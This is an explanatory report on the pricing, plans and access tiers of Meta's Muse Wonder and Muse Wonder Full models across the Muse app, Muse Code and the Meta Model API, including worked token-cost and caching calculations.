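# Pricing and access tiers for Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

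## The two models and the three products that sell them

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are large language models that Meta released on 12 October 2026. Such models are AI programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data, and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Meta designed these two mainly to run agents. An agent takes a goal from its user, works out the steps and carries them out, for example by using a web browser or editing files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies with text.

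Customers reach the models through three Meta products. The Muse app is for the general public, Muse Code is for programmers, and the Meta Model API is for developers who want to build the models into their own products. Meta charges for the three in different ways, and they don't all offer the same models.

### The release of 12 October

Meta's newsroom announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, describes the two models as the company's most capable so far, suited to jobs such as working through an insurance claim, understanding a lease or building an app. The release followed a long and expensive effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pledged billions of dollars and poached researchers, and that Meta's shares rose about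 four per cent on the afternoon of the launch. One of Zuckerberg's hires was Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, who now heads Meta's AI work (The National, 2026).

Wonder's codename inside Meta was Watermelon. According to *Meta推出付费AI模型Muse Wonder 订阅每月20或100美元* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, Wang said Meta wanted agents that would stop making mistakes on tasks like booking a restaurant or checking for vacancies. The company trained the model to try another method when it hit a problem instead of stopping to ask the user every time.

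Meta has its own names for two of the resulting abilities. Active Memory is the ability to carry useful facts about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieve them when they are relevant to the task. Active Focus is the ability to continue working on a difficult task by trying other approaches and recovering from errors, while checking with the user before any important action.

Both models accept text, images, audio and video but respond only in text, as Riley reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). Each has a context window of a million tokens, which is the most material it can consider at once. A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, so a million tokens is roughly the length of several long novels.

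It is less clear how the two models differ. Wonder Full is more capable, and Meta used it for the comparison with rivals in the model card, a technical summary that accompanied the release. In its newsroom announcement, Meta doesn't give either model's size or explain whether Wonder is a separate, smaller model, a reduced version of Wonder Full, or the same model with less computing allowed for each answer. A longer research post from the same day, *Muse Wonder* (2026), mostly describes the two together. Meta trained both on long and varied tasks at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre.

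In that post, Meta compared Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, a model from its earlier and cheaper line. It plotted each model's scores on the kinds of task Meta had targeted in the later stages of training against its scores on kinds Meta had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Spark would predict. That matters for an agent, which will often face combinations of tools and goals it wasn't trained on. But Meta picked the tasks and ran the test, and the plot has no curve for the standard Wonder model, so buyers can't tell from it how far that model shares the advantage.

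### What goes by the name Muse

Meta uses the name Muse for both models and products, which makes reports of the launch easy to misread. In the headline of Keverenge's *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026), "Muse" is an app and "Wonder" is a model that will run inside it. A model runs in Meta's data centres, and customers can use it only through a product that sends it requests and does something with the replies.

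Meta still sells the Muse Spark line alongside Wonder and Wonder Full. It also has models for other purposes, including the image and video generators it presented in July in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

The Muse app is a personal agent for consumers. Users connect it to other apps and services and give it tasks, which it can continue in the background. Each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, with a web browser that the user can watch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the app opened in the United States, on phones and the web, with a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) noted that the app ran on Muse Spark at launch, so having the app does not necessarily mean having Wonder.

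Muse Code is an agent for programmers that runs in the terminal, the window where they type commands. Its subscriptions are separate from the app's. When a programmer asks for a new feature, such an agent reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and revises its work until the tests pass.

The Meta Model API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to Wonder. It has no consumer interface. For example, a company can have its accounting program send a customer's question to Wonder and display the reply. Meta bills the company for the amount of text that passes through the API.

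These products arrived within a few months of each other. Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the date of Kahn's report *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* quoted the company's description of the model as "small and fast by design". Meta was also developing larger models. Its internal name for the Spark family was Avocado, and it kept to fruit names with the later Watermelon.

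An update, Spark 1.1, followed on 9 July (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026). By then developers could reach it through a public preview of the Meta Model API, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. Muse Code entered public beta on 5 August. Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Wang told Axios that it would help prepare the way for personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). The Muse app opened on 8 September, and Wonder followed on 12 October.

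Meta added Wonder to products that were already running on a cheaper model. The Muse app's paid plans were also already on sale, with the $20 and $100 prices dating from September, before anyone outside Meta could use Wonder. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* dates a later model, Muse Ember, to November.

### Fixed fees and metered use

The two common ways to charge for a model are subscriptions and token billing. With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed fee, usually monthly, and may use the product up to some limit. With token billing, the customer pays for each token the model reads or writes.

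The choice between a subscription and token billing determines who bears the risk of heavy use. A subscriber knows the bill in advance, and the seller makes money only if the average subscriber costs less to serve than the fee. Light users help pay for heavy ones. This only works if usage is limited, because a customer can leave an agent running all night. Under token billing, the seller earns something on every request as long as the price covers the cost, but the customer may get a higher bill than expected at the end of the month.

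Sellers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens because a model can process a prompt largely in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. Many sellers add a third, much lower price for cached input, which is text the model has processed recently and can reuse without repeating all the work.

Output also includes text that the customer may never see. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens typically count as output, according to documentation from Vercel, a cloud company that routes developers' requests to many models. A customer who receives a two-line answer can therefore be charged for several pages of text.

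### Why strong models and agents cost more to run

Meta pays to train a model before any customer uses it, then pays to run it for every request. The running cost depends mainly on the model's size. A model consists of a very large number of stored values, called parameters, which it uses in arithmetic to produce each token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, so a model with twice as many parameters in use needs about twice the computing for the same text. It also needs more of the scarce, fast memory on AI chips. Some designs reduce the computing by using only part of the model for each token.

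Stronger models tend to cost more because they tend to be larger. Meta's costs are not public, and the Deccan Herald pointed out in April that the company hadn't disclosed the size of even the first Muse Spark. The list prices are consistent with Wonder costing Meta more than Spark. On 13 October, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed Wonder at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $4.25 for Spark 1.3. These prices don't establish Meta's costs, however, because it may be taking a larger margin on Wonder or a loss on Spark.

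A model's performance depends only partly on its size, because it can also do better by using more computing on each answer. Meta ran Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, and its plot of familiar and unfamiliar tasks shows that both improved as the computing per answer increased. The cost of running the same model therefore depends on the effort level its user chooses.

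Agents multiply all of this. A chatbot typically calls the model once per question. An agent calls it, carries out the action the model has chosen (opening a page, say, or running a test), adds the result to the record of the task, and calls the model again. At each call the model has to take in the whole record so far. If the first prompt has *c* tokens and every step adds *d* more, then over *n* calls the model reads

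*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and on long tasks it takes over.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, adds 2,000 tokens at each step, and needs 50 calls to finish. The input to the last call is 108,000 tokens, well within Wonder's context window. Across all 50 calls, however, the model processes 2.95 million input tokens, 295 times as many as for a single question about the same files. Caching avoids much of this reprocessing, so the cached price matters a lot to anyone who runs agents.

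Developers have other ways to limit the growth. Vercel describes Muse Spark 1.2, the coding-focused version, as built around techniques that include context compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter one, and subagents, which each handle part of the job. Subagents can save time, but each makes its own calls.

Wonder's two advertised abilities probably increase use further. Active Memory adds facts from old conversations to the input, and a model that tries a third approach after two failures makes more calls than one that gives up. The extra use may well be worth the money, since even a cheap failure is worth nothing to the customer, but it makes a persistent agent expensive to offer for a flat fee. In the Muse app, Meta also has to run each agent's virtual machine.

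When the Muse app launched, it still ran on Muse Spark. Wang told Axios at the time that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of people, and that the paid tiers, meant for "real power users", helped cover computing costs.

### Access on launch day

Wonder was available immediately to developers through the Meta Model API and to Muse Code users, while Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta promised that Wonder would "soon power experiences" in the Muse app, starting with subscribers, but gave no date. It also planned to use Wonder later to develop specialised models for all the app's users, so free users might get a model derived from Wonder before, or instead of, Wonder itself.

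Meta gave no reason in its newsroom announcement for keeping Wonder Full off the API. Running cost alone wouldn't explain it, because a seller that bills by the token can raise the price to cover it. One guess is that Meta is short of computing capacity, since a subscription with limits lets it ration use. Another is caution. Riley noted that the model card doesn't rule out Wonder Full reaching Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats when it runs without safeguards, although Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower with them in place.

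| Model | Muse app | Muse Code | Meta Model API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Soon, subscribers first | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Wonder Full | Not announced | Yes, subscribers only | No |

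## The Muse app: a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month

The Muse app's two paid plans were at first for people who wanted to use the app more than the free tier allowed. Five weeks after the app's launch, Meta promised subscribers access to Wonder before other users, so the plans were then supposed to include a better model as well.

### The three levels in September

Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes the app as free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for those who want to do more, but gives no prices or plan names. Axios reported the $20 and $100 monthly prices on launch day, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* identifies the $20 plan as Power and the $100 plan as Maximum. Muse Code also has plans called Power and Maximum, at different prices.

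In his launch-day post, quoted in *Meta Muse pricing* (Samiadjie, 2026), Zuckerberg made the app free "for up to 100M tokens per week" and offered subscriptions to people who use "even more compute". Samiadjie, who writes for eesel AI, a company that sells customer-service agents, advised readers on 9 September not to budget for any particular subscription price because Meta hadn't published one. That was fair advice given Meta's own posts, but Axios, which had interviewed Wang, reported prices of $20 and $100 a month without qualification.

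| Plan | US price a month | Usage limit announced at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million tokens a week |
| Power | $20 | Above the free limit, no figure given |
| Maximum | $100 | Above the free limit, no figure given |

Neither Zuckerberg's statement nor Meta's launch post specified how much use the paid plans allowed, so buyers couldn't tell from either whether Maximum, at five times the price of Power, also allowed five times as much use.

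According to Samiadjie, users on the free tier got the whole agent, including its own cloud computer and browser, connections to their other services, and the ability to shop for them with their approval. The agent pays with a one-time card number from Link, a payment service run by Stripe. Users are charged only for what it buys, with no added fee from Meta.

The paid plans didn't clearly offer more privacy either. Axios reported that Meta could use what people typed to the model unless they opted out. Meta described the opt-out from training as open to people in general and didn't tie it to a plan. It also promised a version for later in the year, called Muse Confidential VM, that would encrypt a user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. Meta gave no price for that version, so it could still charge for it.

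At launch, then, the main thing the two plans sold was quantity.

### How far the free allowance goes

Wang told Axios that Meta expects the free tier to be enough for most people and that subscriptions "help us cover" the cost of computing. Wang did not say they would cover all of it. If most users pay nothing and each of them has a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, subscribers would have to cover their own heavy use and much of everyone else's for the app to break even.

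His expectation about free users looks reasonable for ordinary errands. Samiadjie estimates that one task might take from tens of thousands to a few million tokens, depending on how much browsing it involves. The 50-call task from the previous section, at 2.95 million input tokens, is near the top of that range. A free user could run about 34 such tasks a week, or nearly five a day, and few people have that many errands of that length.

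But if the same agent needed 200 calls instead of 50, it would read about 42 million tokens. Two tasks of that length would use more than four-fifths of the week's allowance, and a third task would exceed it.

Repeated small tasks can also use up the free tier's allowance. Suppose a user asks the agent to watch a flight's price, and each check takes five calls, or 70,000 tokens on the same assumptions as the 50-call task. Hourly checks would use about 12 million tokens a week, well within the free tier's limit, but checks every five minutes would use about 141 million and exceed it. Meta built the app to keep working after people close it, so someone could reach the limit without spending much time in the app.

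These sums assume that Meta counts every token the model reads, including text it has already processed and can take from a cache. It's unclear from Zuckerberg's sentence whether it does. If Meta counted each piece of text only once, the 50-call task would use about 108,000 tokens instead of 2.95 million, and a free user could run more than 900 of them a week. It's also unclear from his sentence whether an agent that reaches the limit would stop until the next week, slow down, or finish its current task first.

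The allowance is generous on either reading. At the Meta Model API's list price of $1.25 per million, a developer would pay $125 to send 100 million input tokens to Spark 1.3, or over $500 a month to do so every week. These figures overstate what a free user costs Meta, because cached text is much cheaper to process, hardly anyone will use the full allowance, and the list price presumably includes a margin. Still, they help explain why Meta wants heavy users to pay and might hesitate to give everyone a more expensive model on the same terms.

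### The $199.99 price Meta considered

Meta had thought about charging much more. On 3 June Jyoti Mann of The Information, a technology news site, reported from internal documents that the company was considering several pricing tiers for a consumer agent it then called Hatch, including a premium option at $199.99 a month.

The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month* adds that the documents showed a free version and a subscription called Hatch Plus, with usage limits five to ten times higher. Meta wanted Hatch to be an easier version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent popular with technical users. Hatch would send emails, schedule appointments and build small software tools from plain-language descriptions. Muse does all of this and appears to be Hatch under its final name.

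The report described a price Meta was considering, and Meta didn't adopt it for the app. The Next Web (2026) wrote on 26 August, less than two weeks before the launch, that the final price was not set. The top plan launched at $100, half the $200 in the documents. Meta does charge $200 for the top plan of Muse Code, a separate product for programmers. The later articles add little support for the original claim, since The Next Web's account of the tiers comes from The Information's reporting.

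The documents can't reliably fill the gap in the published limits, because Meta had changed the scheme by September. The Next Web describes their multiple, five to ten times the free allowance, as applying to daily capacity, whereas Meta launched the free tier with a weekly limit. Meta may also have dropped the multiple along with the price. If it kept the multiple, a subscriber would get between 500 million and a billion tokens a week.

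The change from a daily to a weekly allowance probably helps users, because agents have uneven workloads. Someone planning a house move may want to use most of a week's allowance in one afternoon, and a daily cap would interrupt the job.

The Next Web interpreted the $199.99 price more as a monthly charge for computing than as the price of an assistant. To show how much computing agents can use, it cited OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month by using agents at scale. The interpretation is consistent with the reason Wang gave for the paid plans in September.

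### When subscribers get Wonder

The launch of Wonder on 12 October complicated this arrangement. *Meta (Facebook) lansează modelul de inteligență artificială Muse Wonder* (2026), from the Romanian business site StartupCafe, reported the next day that Wonder was available through monthly subscriptions of $20 or $100. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) said Muse users "will need a monthly subscription" to get Wonder, at prices from $20 to $100. Both articles summarised a CNBC report, which StartupCafe got through a Romanian news agency, so they amount to one source.

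Meta had promised only that Wonder would come to the Muse app "soon", and to subscribers first. A quick reader of MediaPost or StartupCafe would instead conclude that anyone who paid Meta $20 that day could use the model there. MediaPost's future tense fits Meta's schedule, because users would need a subscription once the model arrived, but StartupCafe's present tense doesn't.

The Rundown University's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026), a guide published on launch day, also treats the app as a separate rollout. Its testers tried Wonder through Muse Code. Meta's own wording is better evidence of its timetable than a summary of a news report, so the prices in the press are best understood as what a user would have to pay for Wonder once it reached the app.

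It is unclear when that happened, or whether Power and Maximum subscribers were to receive the model together. "Subscribers" would ordinarily mean both groups, and the price range in MediaPost's summary also suggests both, but neither is a firm commitment to give the model to people on the $20 plan.

Meta also did not say in its launch posts whether it would cap Wonder use separately. It would have good reason to, because at the API's list prices Wonder costs 3.2 times as much as Spark 1.3 per input token and 4.7 times as much per output token. If Meta let subscribers use as many tokens on Wonder as they had on Spark, a heavy user on the $20 plan could become several times more expensive to serve for the same fee. Meta could deal with this by setting a smaller allowance for Wonder or by deducting more from the allowance for each Wonder token.

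It could also use Wonder for only some of the work. The research post hints at this, since Meta said there that Wonder would "also power artifact generation" and processes that need more intelligence. Artifacts are interactive items the agent builds for its user, and TechRepublic gives spending trackers and study guides as examples. A subscriber's agent might then use Wonder to build a tracker and a cheaper model to handle routine email. The subscriber would be paying for access to Wonder without using it most of the time, and might not notice.

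Meta's sentence about artifacts doesn't mention subscribers, although the one before it does. This could mean that free users would sometimes benefit from Wonder too, when they ask for an artifact. The more cautious reading is that the whole passage describes the rollout to subscribers.

Someone deciding whether to buy the $20 plan can't tell from the price alone whether the app includes Wonder, or how much of it. The Rundown University advises readers to confirm what their own account offers, which is sensible for anyone subscribing only for the new model.

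### The November models

Meta promised in October that people who don't pay would get specialised models, different from those for paying users. On 6 November it released some, trained using Wonder, for the Muse app and for Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant.

Developers can use one model to train another in several ways. The most common is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate answers or worked examples produced by a large one. The large model can also invent practice tasks or grade the small model's attempts. With any of these methods, the developer pays to run the large model mainly during training. Users' requests then go to the small model, which is usually much cheaper to run. This makes it practical to offer the small model free to a very large number of people.

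Meta said the new models forgot critical information 2.4 times less and were 67% better at getting unstuck. The first figure concerns the kind of ability it calls Active Memory in Wonder, and the second the kind it calls Active Focus. Both matter in an agent because users don't want to repeat a nut allergy before every restaurant booking or have the agent give up at the first broken web form.

Meta left out the baseline and the method of measurement, so it is hard to know how large the improvements are. "2.4 times less" presumably means that the rate of forgetting fell to 1/2.4 of what it was, a reduction of about 58%. If the earlier model forgot 24 of every 100 important facts, the new one would forget 10, but most users would never notice a drop from 2.4 to 1.

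The 67% improvement in getting unstuck is even more ambiguous. If the earlier model recovered from 30 of every 100 dead ends, the new one might recover from 50. Or failures might have fallen by 67%, from 70 to about 23, in which case the new model recovers from 77. The significance of the improvement also depends on which model Meta used for comparison, since an early version of Spark would be easier to beat than Spark 1.3. Meta would also need to define "critical information" and "stuck" before anyone else could repeat the tests.

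With the November release, free users get a model derived from Wonder instead of Wonder itself. The derived model may be nearly as good at the errands Meta trained it for. But specialised models tend to do less well on tasks outside their training, and in October Meta advertised breadth as one of the main advantages of the Wonder series. Meta's two figures compare the new models with something earlier, but a person thinking of subscribing would want a comparison with Wonder.

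The release may also weaken the case for the $20 plan. If the free model remembers well and keeps going when it meets an obstacle, people with ordinary errands have less reason to pay for Wonder, and the plans would again mainly be a way to buy more usage. That would fit Wang's original account that most people never need to subscribe.

### Prices in India

Meta at first offered the app only in the United States. India later appeared likely to follow, with reported prices of ₹1,799 and ₹8,999 a month. Those prices were still unconfirmed on 10 November, and it is unclear whether the app launched there.

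If the figures are right, Meta was planning to charge Indians about as much as Americans. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the two prices would come to almost exactly $20 and $100, as in the United States. Incomes in India are far lower, so the free tier would probably matter more there. The reported figures don't include a usage limit for it.

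## The Meta Model API: paying for Wonder by the token

Unlike the Muse app, the Meta Model API has no monthly plans. A developer opens an account, creates a key (a secret code that identifies the account) and pays by the token. The service opened in July with Spark 1.1. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Three months later Meta added Wonder at a much higher price.

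### Wonder's rates beside Spark's

| Charge | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark 1.3 | Wonder's price as a multiple of Spark's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $4.00 | $1.25 | 3.2 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.15 | 1.3 |
| Output, per million tokens | $20.00 | $4.25 | 4.7 |

The Rundown University took Wonder's rates from Meta's product page on launch day. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* listed the same figures the next morning, taken from the reseller OpenRouter. Spark's standard rates come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, a product page that predates Wonder's release. Meta also sells Spark much more cheaply to customers who let Meta train on their data.

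Wonder's price doesn't seem to have changed in its first month. OpenRouter still listed it at $4 and $20 after 15 October, and the highest input price in LLM Reference's *Meta Model API Models* (2026), refreshed on 10 November, was still $4.00.

The price gap between Wonder and Spark is widest for output, so the extra cost of Wonder depends on how much the model writes. In an example from The Rundown University, a request with 20,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $0.18 on Wonder and about $0.046 on Spark. Output makes up a fifth of the tokens in that request but more than half of its cost on Wonder.

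Wonder's context window is 1,048,576 tokens, and a single reply can run to 943,718. At list prices, filling the window with new input would cost $4.19, and a maximum-length reply would cost $18.87. Few requests will come near these limits, but a developer who forgets to cap reply length could get an unexpectedly large bill.

Some sellers charge more per token for very long prompts. Meta doesn't do this for Spark, and Wonder's listing has only one set of rates. But Muse Ember, the cheap model Meta added in November, costs three times as much per token on requests above 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Meta could presumably start charging more for long prompts to Wonder too.

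### Reasoning, searches and video

Hidden reasoning makes the output charge the hardest part of the bill to predict. *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (Adi, 2026) reports that Meta bills Spark's reasoning tokens at the output rate and returns a count of them with the response.

Adi of eesel AI described the rule about a week before Wonder came out, and Meta didn't restate it in the launch announcement. But Wonder is also a reasoning model and Meta sells it through the same API, so developers should assume they will pay $20 per million tokens for its reasoning until Meta says otherwise.

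Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, found that Spark 1.1 produced about 22,000 output tokens per benchmark task, according to Adi. That much output costs about 9 cents at Spark's rate and 44 cents at Wonder's. Wonder may use more or fewer tokens than Spark on the same task, and the price list doesn't show which.

Developers can limit this by lowering the reasoning effort, which Adi thinks affects the bill more than the choice of model. That claim seems too strong now that Wonder is available, though Wonder on a low setting could still cost less than Spark on a high one.

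A new version of a model can also change the cost of a job even if the rates stay the same. *Day 0 support*, from LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, reports Meta's internal finding that Spark 1.3 used roughly 25% fewer tokens than Spark 1.2. Meta charged the same rates for both, so if that finding holds for a customer's own work, upgrading lowered the cost by about a quarter.

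Web searches cost extra, reportedly $0.003 each for Wonder. Meta charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches for Spark, or $0.0025 each, so the Wonder figure may be the same fee after rounding. If not, the difference is only 50 cents per 1,000 searches. The text a search returns is likely to cost more than the search itself, because it is billed as new input. For Wonder, 5,000 tokens of results would cost two cents, nearly seven times the search fee.

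On Spark, Meta converts images, audio and video into tokens and charges the ordinary input rate. If it does the same for Wonder, a developer who wants to process hours of video will need to run a sample first to find out how many tokens an hour contains.

### What caching does to the bill

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to the model to answer questions about a large set of files. On each call, the model reads the same 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000. In total, it reads 50 × 100,000 = 5 million tokens and writes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000.

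Without caching, Meta charges the full input rate for all 5 million tokens. If every call after the first reads from the cache, Meta charges the full rate for the first 100,000 tokens and the cached rate for the other 4.9 million (49 × 100,000). In the table below, the first number in each sum is in millions of tokens.

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder, no caching | 5 × $4.00 = $20.00 | None | 0.05 × $20.00 = $1.00 | $21.00 |
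| Spark 1.3, no caching | 5 × $1.25 = $6.25 | None | 0.05 × $4.25 = $0.2125 | About $6.46 |
| Wonder, with caching | 0.1 × $4.00 = $0.40 | 4.9 × $0.20 = $0.98 | 0.05 × $20.00 = $1.00 | $2.38 |
| Spark 1.3, with caching | 0.1 × $1.25 = $0.125 | 4.9 × $0.15 = $0.735 | 0.05 × $4.25 = $0.2125 | About $1.07 |

For this kind of work, caching reduces the cost difference between Wonder and Spark from $14.54 to $1.31. Wonder costs 3.2 times as much as Spark without caching and 2.2 times as much with it. The gap narrows because Meta takes 95% off Wonder's $4.00 input price for cached text but only 88% off Spark's $1.25, which leaves the cached rates five cents apart.

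However, caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which accounts for $1.00 of Wonder's $2.38. Adi prices Spark on a mix with much more output: seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output. That mix costs $0.78 per million tokens on Spark and would cost $2.94 on Wonder, or 3.8 times as much.

Without caching, that mix would cost $1.55 and $5.60, a ratio of 3.6. Caching still narrows the gap in dollars, but it makes Wonder slightly more expensive relative to Spark because output makes up more of the remaining bill. The lesson from the 50-call example therefore applies best to agents that read a lot and write little, and less to those that do a lot of hidden reasoning.

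The example is also simpler than real work, partly because an agent's record usually grows, as it did in the first section. That agent sends 108,000 new tokens and resends about 2.84 million that the model has already processed. With perfect caching, the input would cost $1.00 on Wonder and $0.56 on Spark, compared with $11.80 and $3.69 without caching.

Caching is rarely perfect, though. On Spark, Meta automatically caches the stable beginning of a prompt, but only text that matches from the start counts. A developer whose program puts the current time at the top of every prompt would pay the full rate for everything after it. Cached text may also expire if the agent waits too long between calls. Adi cites an OpenRouter estimate that caching can cut Spark 1.1's effective price to 60 to 80% below the list price, less than the 83% saving for Spark in the example.

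The example also assumes that both models need 50 calls. A stronger model might need fewer, since it should make fewer mistakes that it then has to fix. To cost less than Spark's 50 calls, Wonder would have to finish within 17 calls with caching, or 15 without. That would be hard on a job Spark can do reliably. If Spark often fails, the comparison changes, because the developer also pays for the failed attempts and perhaps for a person to fix the result.

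### Rate limits and countries

Meta also limits how fast customers can use the API. According to Adi, each team on Spark's standard tier can make 3,000 requests and use 4 million tokens a minute. LiteLLM gives the same limit on requests. All of a team's keys share one quota, so creating more keys doesn't raise the limit. Meta gave no limits for Wonder in its launch announcement. They may be lower, since Wonder is probably more expensive to run.

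If Spark's limits do apply, agents will usually reach the token limit first. The agent in the 50-call example uses 101,000 tokens a call, so a team could make only 39 such calls a minute if cached tokens count toward the limit. The limit of 3,000 requests would matter only to a team whose requests averaged less than about 1,300 tokens. Many customers would exhaust their budgets before reaching either limit, because 4 million new input tokens a minute on Wonder would cost $960 an hour.

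At first, only developers in the United States could use the API. Meta later described the service on its developer site as a public preview with "expanded global access", but Adi found no list of the countries this covered. The description also predates Wonder, so it doesn't show where Meta sells the new model.

A company outside the United States should make a test call from its own account before it plans a product around Wonder. When the API opened, new accounts came with $20 of free credit. If Meta still offers the credit and lets customers spend it on Wonder, it would pay for eight runs of the 50-call example with caching, or slightly less than one run without caching.

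### Buying Wonder through OpenRouter

Developers can also get Wonder through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's *Meta* (2026) lists Wonder at Meta's own prices of $4 and $20. The advantage is that a developer can switch between Wonder and a rival's model by changing a name in the code.

OpenRouter doesn't add price competition, because Meta is the only company that runs Wonder. OpenRouter (2026) says it forwards every request for the discounted version of Spark 1.3 to a single host, and it presumably does the same for Wonder. If Meta's service goes down or Meta raises the price, OpenRouter's customers can't get the model elsewhere.

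Spark customers are in a better position. On 15 October OpenRouter added Muse Spark Open, a version with open weights that other companies can download and run themselves. It cost the same as Spark 1.3 on OpenRouter, but another host could in principle charge less.

OpenRouter had processed 103 billion tokens with Wonder and 111 billion with the standard Spark 1.3, which had been on sale for almost six weeks longer. OpenRouter doesn't specify the period these totals cover, so they don't show how quickly developers adopted Wonder, but some were clearly willing to pay for it. OpenRouter had processed far more tokens, about 3 trillion, with the discounted version of Spark 1.3.

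### No API access to Wonder Full

At launch, Meta published no token price for Wonder Full and offered the model only on Muse Code's Power and Maximum plans. A Muse Code subscription covers only usage through a special Muse Code credential, and Meta bills usage through any other API key by the token.

This matters to anyone building a product. Suppose a company sells software that checks tenants' leases for unfair terms. Its programmers could subscribe to Muse Code and use Wonder Full to write the software. But the finished software would have to send each uploaded lease to a model, and Wonder is the most capable Meta model available through the API.

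Meta's results for Wonder Full are therefore a poor guide to how good the company's product would be. The Rundown University notes, for example, that Wonder Full scored highest of the models Meta compared on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, two tests of long software tasks. Developers choosing a model for the API need to look at the standard model's scores instead, and preferably try that model on some of their own leases.

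Wonder Full still seems to have been missing from the API a month later. It wasn't among the ten Meta models on OpenRouter after 15 October. LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* (2026) counted seven models in Meta's own service on 10 November, none with an input price above Wonder's $4.00, and Meta would be unlikely to sell its most capable model at or below Wonder's price. This evidence is indirect and covers only public prices, so it doesn't rule out private arrangements with large customers.

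## Muse Code: Wonder Full on the $50 and $200 plans

Wonder Full costs at least $50 a month because Meta offered it only on the two most expensive Muse Code subscriptions. Meta had been selling Muse Code for almost ten weeks before it released the model, and in that time had switched the tool from token billing to monthly plans.

### From token billing to monthly plans

Muse Code's public beta opened on 5 August 2026 for macOS and Linux. MacRumors' *Meta's New Mac Coding Agent Costs Up to 20x Less* (2026) described it as Meta's equivalent of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and its first major push into coding agents. Muse Code ran on Spark 1.2, a model Meta released the same day, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*.

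During the beta, Muse Code had no price of its own, and its users paid the same rates as developers on the Meta Model API. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code pricing* found that the "Models and pricing" section of Meta's product page held only a table of Spark's token rates. eesel AI also searched the page for nine words, including "subscription", "plan", "limit" and "cap", and found none.

That suited people who wanted to try the tool. At Spark's standard rates, the 50-call job from the previous section costs about $1.07 with caching. A programmer who ran one such job on each of 21 working days would pay about $22 a month, and one who ran ten a day would pay about $225. The bill was also hard to predict, since Muse Code can divide a job among several subagents.

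Meta ended the beta on 31 August and introduced monthly plans, the cheapest at $5. It announced the change on its developer site in "Muse Code: New plans and features". As with the Muse app, Wonder arrived after the subscriptions, in this case by about six weeks. By then Muse Code also ran on Windows, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026).

Meta seems to have kept token billing alongside the plans. In its October announcement, Meta offered Wonder through "Muse Code" but Wonder Full to "Muse Code subscribers", a distinction that makes sense only if some people use Muse Code without subscribing.

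### The four plans

Le Recul's *Muse Wonder : Meta affirme avoir rattrapé OpenAI et Anthropic* (16 October 2026) gives the fullest list of plans, with prices from Meta's Muse Code page. Le Recul is a French site that checks AI companies' claims. The last column below divides each plan's price by its usage, counting the Everyday plan's allowance as one unit.

| Plan | Price a month | Models | Usage compared with Everyday | Price per unit of usage |
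|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Usage | $5 | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, Muse Image | 1 | $5.00 |
| High Usage | $15 | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, Muse Image | 5 times | $3.00 |
| Power Usage | $50 | The same, plus Muse Wonder Full | 20 times | $2.50 |
| Maximum Usage | $200 | The same, plus Muse Wonder Full | 80 times | $2.50 |

Anyone willing to work in a terminal can therefore get standard Wonder for $5 a month, a quarter of the price of the Muse app's cheaper plan. Muse Image probably adds little to the value of the plans, because Meta sells it on the API for a cent an image.

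High costs three times as much as Everyday and gives five times the usage. Maximum costs four times as much as Power and gives four times the usage, so a programmer who is unsure which of those two to buy can start with Power without paying more per unit of usage.

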